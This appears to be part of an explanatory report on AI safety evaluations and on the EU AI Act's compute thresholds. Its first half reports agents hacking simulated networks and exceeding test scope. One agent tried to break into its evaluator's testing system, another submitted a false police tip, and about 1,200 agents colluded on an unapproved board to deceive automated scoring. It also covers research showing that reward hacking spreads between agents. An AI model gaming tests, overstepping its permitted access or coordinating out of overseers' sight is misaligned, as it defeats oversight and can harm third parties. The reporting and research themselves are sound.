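A low cheating rate also doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the best in another Gray Swan test, which measured how well agents resist instructions hidden in the material they read. A company choosing an agent to process invoices from strangers might reasonably care more about that result than about cheating.

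### How capability raises the stakes

More capable models can do more damage when they misbehave, even if they don't misbehave more often. AISI tested whether models could take over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run without human help, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

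GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a network, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions were favourable because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore measured capability, and doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

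Other outside tests found a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on security problems with no planted weakness.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard problems than on medium ones. As in Zhou and colleagues' older study, human judgments of difficulty did not reliably predict where a model would fail. A reviewer who saw GPT-6 Astra struggle with medium problems might wrongly have assumed that it could not solve hard ones.

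These results change how to read the coding simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra received fewer than half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's incidents did more than about 2.1 times as much damage on average as Sol's, the newer model's total expected harm would still be higher. The flagged cases included stealing credentials and getting around safeguards, and a model better at attacking networks could do more damage with stolen credentials.

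OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra in response to the model's greater capability. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests in tests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users OpenAI considers high-risk, and OpenAI monitors more of their activity. In this case, the more capable model gets more oversight because of what it can do, which OpenAI can measure without knowing how the network works.

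### Incidents that depended on autonomy and access

A small model can also cause trouble if people give it internet access. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Filling in the web form took little capability. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites during its evaluations and internal use. The police had marked the tip as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

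AISI had a similar problem that month. It gave agents live internet access during a cybersecurity test so that they could download tools, and told them which systems were off limits. It later found 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the other company was Anthropic. In an earlier AISI test, a mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system, but failed because AISI had secured the system well.

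Agents can also influence one another. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scoring, according to Faisal. OpenAI agents in the test also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When it showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier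 seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing agents one at a time would have missed most of this cheating. Both groups used the same models, so the difference came from what the agents could see of one another's work. A company that runs many agents should therefore reject a cheat and also remove it from the agents' shared records.

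More autonomous models also produce more work for people to check. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they quote an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the amount of output could overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces anything too advanced for an expert to understand. Even code that is as easy to read as a scorecard could go unchecked if reviewers don't have time to read it.

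## The EU AI Act and thresholds based on computing power

People can't read a large language model the way they read a scorecard, so a law that supervises some models more closely needs another way to choose them. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of training computation, but only for the most capable models. For most other systems, the duties depend on what people use them for, and the Act excludes some simple software.

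The European Commission, which proposed the Act, justifies it partly on the grounds that AI systems are opaque. According to the Commission's *AI Act* page, people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether a job applicant or benefit claimant was unfairly disadvantaged. That argument suggests stricter rules for systems that are harder to understand, but how understandable a system is plays almost no part in how the Act classifies it.

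### Software too simple to count as AI

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The word "infers" excludes most ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet, in which a person has specified every step from input to output.

The European Commission first released guidelines on this definition in February 2025. The July version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), describes four groups of systems that fall outside it.

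| Group | Why the Commission leaves it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Help with mathematical optimisation | It only speeds up or approximates established methods | Software that predicts traffic on a satellite network to share out bandwidth |
| Basic data processing | It follows fixed instructions that people wrote | A database search for last month's customers |
| Classical heuristics | It applies rules of thumb without learning from data | A chess program that rates positions by preset rules |
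| Simple prediction | A basic statistical rule performs as well | Using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast |

These groups don't consistently match the simplest systems. The first includes machine learning, possibly a large neural network, that imitates cloud physics inside a weather model. But early expert systems for medical diagnosis still count as AI, although they draw their conclusions from facts and rules that experts wrote down. The Commission counts systems that reason from encoded knowledge, but not those that only carry out fixed instructions. A program with a dozen if-then rules could be hard to classify.

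Robodebt's income-averaging formula would clearly count as basic data processing, because people wrote every step and the software learned nothing from data. A European agency could therefore run the same scheme without any duties under the AI Act, even though the Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits and who must pay them back. If the agency replaced the formula with a model trained on past cases, it would have to meet the full set of duties, even if the model made far fewer mistakes.

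Legislators can reasonably reply that a law on AI can't also cover every calculation a government makes. Robodebt was already unlawful under Australian law, and a European version would still have to comply with welfare law and with the privacy rules on automated decisions. But the exclusion means that nobody would have to test the formula under the AI Act before sending out letters.

### Whether a logistic regression is an AI system

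Logistic regression is a harder case, and it matters more because so many credit scorecards use it. The Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It adds that such systems can infer, but not beyond basic data processing, and that long-established use can be a sign of this limit.

Some readers took this to cover regression models in general. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, also called the wording explicit.

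The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) disagrees in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), arguing that the exclusion covers regression only when it is used to speed up other calculations. The Commission distinguishes software that makes a system run more efficiently from software that adjusts how the system makes decisions. A regression that helps decide who is eligible for benefits is the second kind, so ICCL thinks the Act applies to it. ICCL also argues that the age of a method should be irrelevant, and that the Act's introduction treats "learning, reasoning or modelling" as enough to go beyond basic data processing.

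ICCL's reading fits the rest of the guidelines better. The Commission describes supervised learning as learning from examples with known outcomes, which is how a lender fits a scorecard to past loans. A scorecard also does much better than the averages the Commission gives as examples of simple prediction, because a lender that predicted the average default rate for everyone could not tell safe applicants from risky ones. The Commission could argue that logistic regression is itself a "basic statistical learning rule", a term it doesn't define, but then many traditional scorecards would fall outside a law that names credit scoring as a high-risk use.

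The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The Dutch childcare benefit model was also a logistic regression, so whether the Act would cover a similar model today depends on the same disputed paragraph.

### Uses that make a system high-risk

According to the Commission's guidelines, the Act imposes no duties on most software that counts as AI. The main exception is high-risk systems. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a toy, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* names the eight areas in that list.

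| Area | Example of a high-risk use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by their faces |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or power supply |
| Education | Scoring exams |
| Employment | Sorting CVs |
| Essential services | Credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits |
| Law enforcement | Assessing whether evidence is reliable |
| Migration | Examining asylum applications |
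| Justice | Helping a judge apply the law to a case |

Under the AI Act, the same model can be high-risk in one use and not in another. A bank might use a network to score loan applicants or to calculate how much capital it must hold. DLA Piper (2026) notes that software for the capital calculation is typically outside the high-risk category, as long as the bank doesn't also intend it for judging borrowers' creditworthiness. American bank supervisors would probably call both uses highly material. The regimes differ because the AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights, while bank supervision mainly protects the bank.

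A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, that is, automatically evaluate personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work. A developer who relies on the exemption must document the reasons and register the system.

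In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on these rules. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission interprets the employment and credit categories broadly in the draft. Addleshaw Goddard adds that having a person make the final decision doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. This is stricter than the OCC's approach, in which human approval of each payment could lower an agent's risk class.

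The Commission can add uses to Annex III, and the Act tells it what to consider. The text as amended appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The criteria include:

- how widely people use the system, and how much harm it has done or could do
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it
- whether the people affected can opt out, and how vulnerable they are
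- how easily someone can reverse the outcome
- how much the system benefits people, and what protection other laws give.

The criteria include neither the model's complexity nor whether anyone can understand how it works. The closest criterion is the nature and amount of data that the system processes.

### The same duties for a scorecard and a neural network

Suppose an employer wants software to shortlist job applicants. It could buy a scorecard that rates them on six inputs, such as years of experience, using weights the developer fitted to past hiring results. Or it could buy a neural network that reads whole CVs. If the scorecard counts as an AI system, the Act treats both products as high-risk and gives their developers the same duties.

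| Duty | What the developer must do | How the work differs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against measures chosen in advance | Very little, since both tests need only scores and outcomes |
| Data | Check the training data for errors, gaps and bias | The network's data include thousands of full CVs |
| Documentation and logs | Describe the design and performance, and let the system record events automatically | The scorecard's design fits on one page |
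| Transparency | Tell the employer what the system can do, where it fails and how to interpret its output | The scorecard's points show how it reached each score, while the network may need a post-hoc explanation |
| Human oversight | Make it possible for people to monitor, override and stop the system | Both are equally easy to override, but a single score from the network is harder to judge |
| Accuracy and security | Keep errors low and resist tampering | Applicants could hide text in a CV to fool the network, or lie about their experience to either system |

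This seems a sensible way to treat the two products, because an applicant who loses a job because of a faulty system is no better off if the system was simple. The scorecard's simplicity still makes most of the duties easier for its developer to meet.

Simple models still need all of them. For example, the scorecard might give two points for ten years of work without a break. A reviewer could see that this might disadvantage women who had taken maternity leave, but not how many lost a place on the shortlist because of it. To find out, the developer would have to compare the results for men and women, and the same comparison works for the network.

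The apartment-price experiments suggest that human oversight is the duty most likely to fall short. An employer could give its staff the power to override either system and find that they rarely use it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The main dates are now as follows.

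| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the first bans, such as on social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images made without consent |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
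| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and in national governments' preparations as reasons for the delay. Standards tell developers in detail how to comply, and those who follow the official ones are presumed to meet the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

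### How the 10²⁵ threshold works

Rules based on a list of uses don't work well for a large language model, because its developer can't know everything that customers will do with it. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. All their developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

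Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act ties this to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication.

The usual estimate of training compute is:

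training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 models from 2024 are convenient examples because Meta published their sizes.

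| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The smaller model is at about 63% of the threshold, and the larger is at almost four times the threshold. The estimate covers only the main stage of training, but later stages, such as reinforcement learning, also count towards the legal total and could push a model just below the threshold over it.

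A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the computation used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is capable enough or has enough users.

Once a model is in this class, its developer must also:

- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
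- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the code's four roles for managing systemic risk within a company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

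None of these duties requires a developer to explain how the network reaches its answers. For models that nobody can fully explain, the Act relies on tests, security and incident reports.

### California and New York

Two American states also set thresholds based on training compute, but theirs are ten times higher. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's.

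| Law | Training operations | Revenue condition | Time to report a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | Without undue delay |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Main duties apply above $500 million a year | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Main duties apply above $500 million a year | 72 hours |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below both American ones. A model of that size would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The large companies covered by the state laws must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

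The revenue condition spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it is unrelated to a model's capabilities. A start-up with little revenue could train a model as powerful as a large company's and have fewer duties.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a similar threshold in the US. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

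### The case for counting computation

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the usual case for regulating compute. Large training runs are detectable because they need big data centres and a lot of power. Governments can restrict who gets the necessary chips. Compute can also be expressed as a number, which makes it easier to write into law than capability or danger.

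A developer can also estimate how much computing power training will use before it starts. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, so the developer would know weeks ahead that the extra duties would apply. Capability tests, by contrast, require a trained model, and some models cheat on them.

The reported figure for training compute is less reliable than it seems because it comes from the developer. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify these figures. Training split among several data centres or countries could be hard to check.

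### The case against it

The most basic objection is that the same amount of computation produces more capable models every year as training methods improve. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model gains abilities without repeating the computation that produced them. Increasingly capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold.

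The threshold also covers models that newer ones have surpassed. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but the 10²⁵ figure changes only if someone amends it. Llama 3.1 405B was near the frontier in 2024 and is far behind it now, yet it is still above the threshold.

Another objection is that developers can add capability after training. In Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a review of how governments could regulate AI at the time of use, the EU threshold and the revoked American one both ignore computation done when people run a model. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 10% of its attempts, and software can check whether an answer works. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

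1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A system can become far more capable in practice without any change in its training compute. Ansari suggests that by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts, a developer might need only 10²⁴ training operations to reach a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. He also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning an existing model or reusing parts of one.

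The AI researcher Sara Hooker goes further. In Ansari's summary, she argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and not always in the same direction. More compute can sometimes reduce risk, for instance if a developer uses it to make a model refuse dangerous requests.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes small models that the Ukrainian military runs on modest hardware. They have millions of parameters, making them about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. They fall far below any compute threshold, while a huge model with no military use can exceed one. This counts against using compute as a general measure of danger, though it isn't a gap in the AI Act, which doesn't apply to military systems.

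They also think compute thresholds are politically fragile. If a government never defines the harm it wants to prevent, companies can turn the debate into one about industrial competitiveness, and officials have no agreed test for whether a looser limit is safe.

### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points but reply that compute is only a first filter. It picks out the few models that deserve a closer look, and tests of what those models can do then determine how much supervision they need. Ansari agrees that thresholds are useful as a filter but not sufficient.

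The reply works well for models above the compute threshold. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to run some unnecessary tests but can ask the Commission to remove the model from the class. The tests on simulated networks also support the assumption that more capable models can do more damage, although newer or more expensive models don't consistently misbehave more often.

This defence works less well for models below the threshold, because the Act triggers no test unless somebody notices them. The Commission could fix this by using its power to designate smaller models, but it would have to find a capable distilled model among the many that nobody is required to evaluate. The defence therefore depends on the Commission's efforts to look below the threshold.

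The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Ansari reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The higher threshold would match the one in the American states and exclude many models that are no longer near the frontier, but efficient or distilled models could use more compute and still fall below it. It might also soon be outdated. Ansari puts the doubling time of training compute for the leading models at about six months, which means a tenfold increase in about 20 months, and the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.
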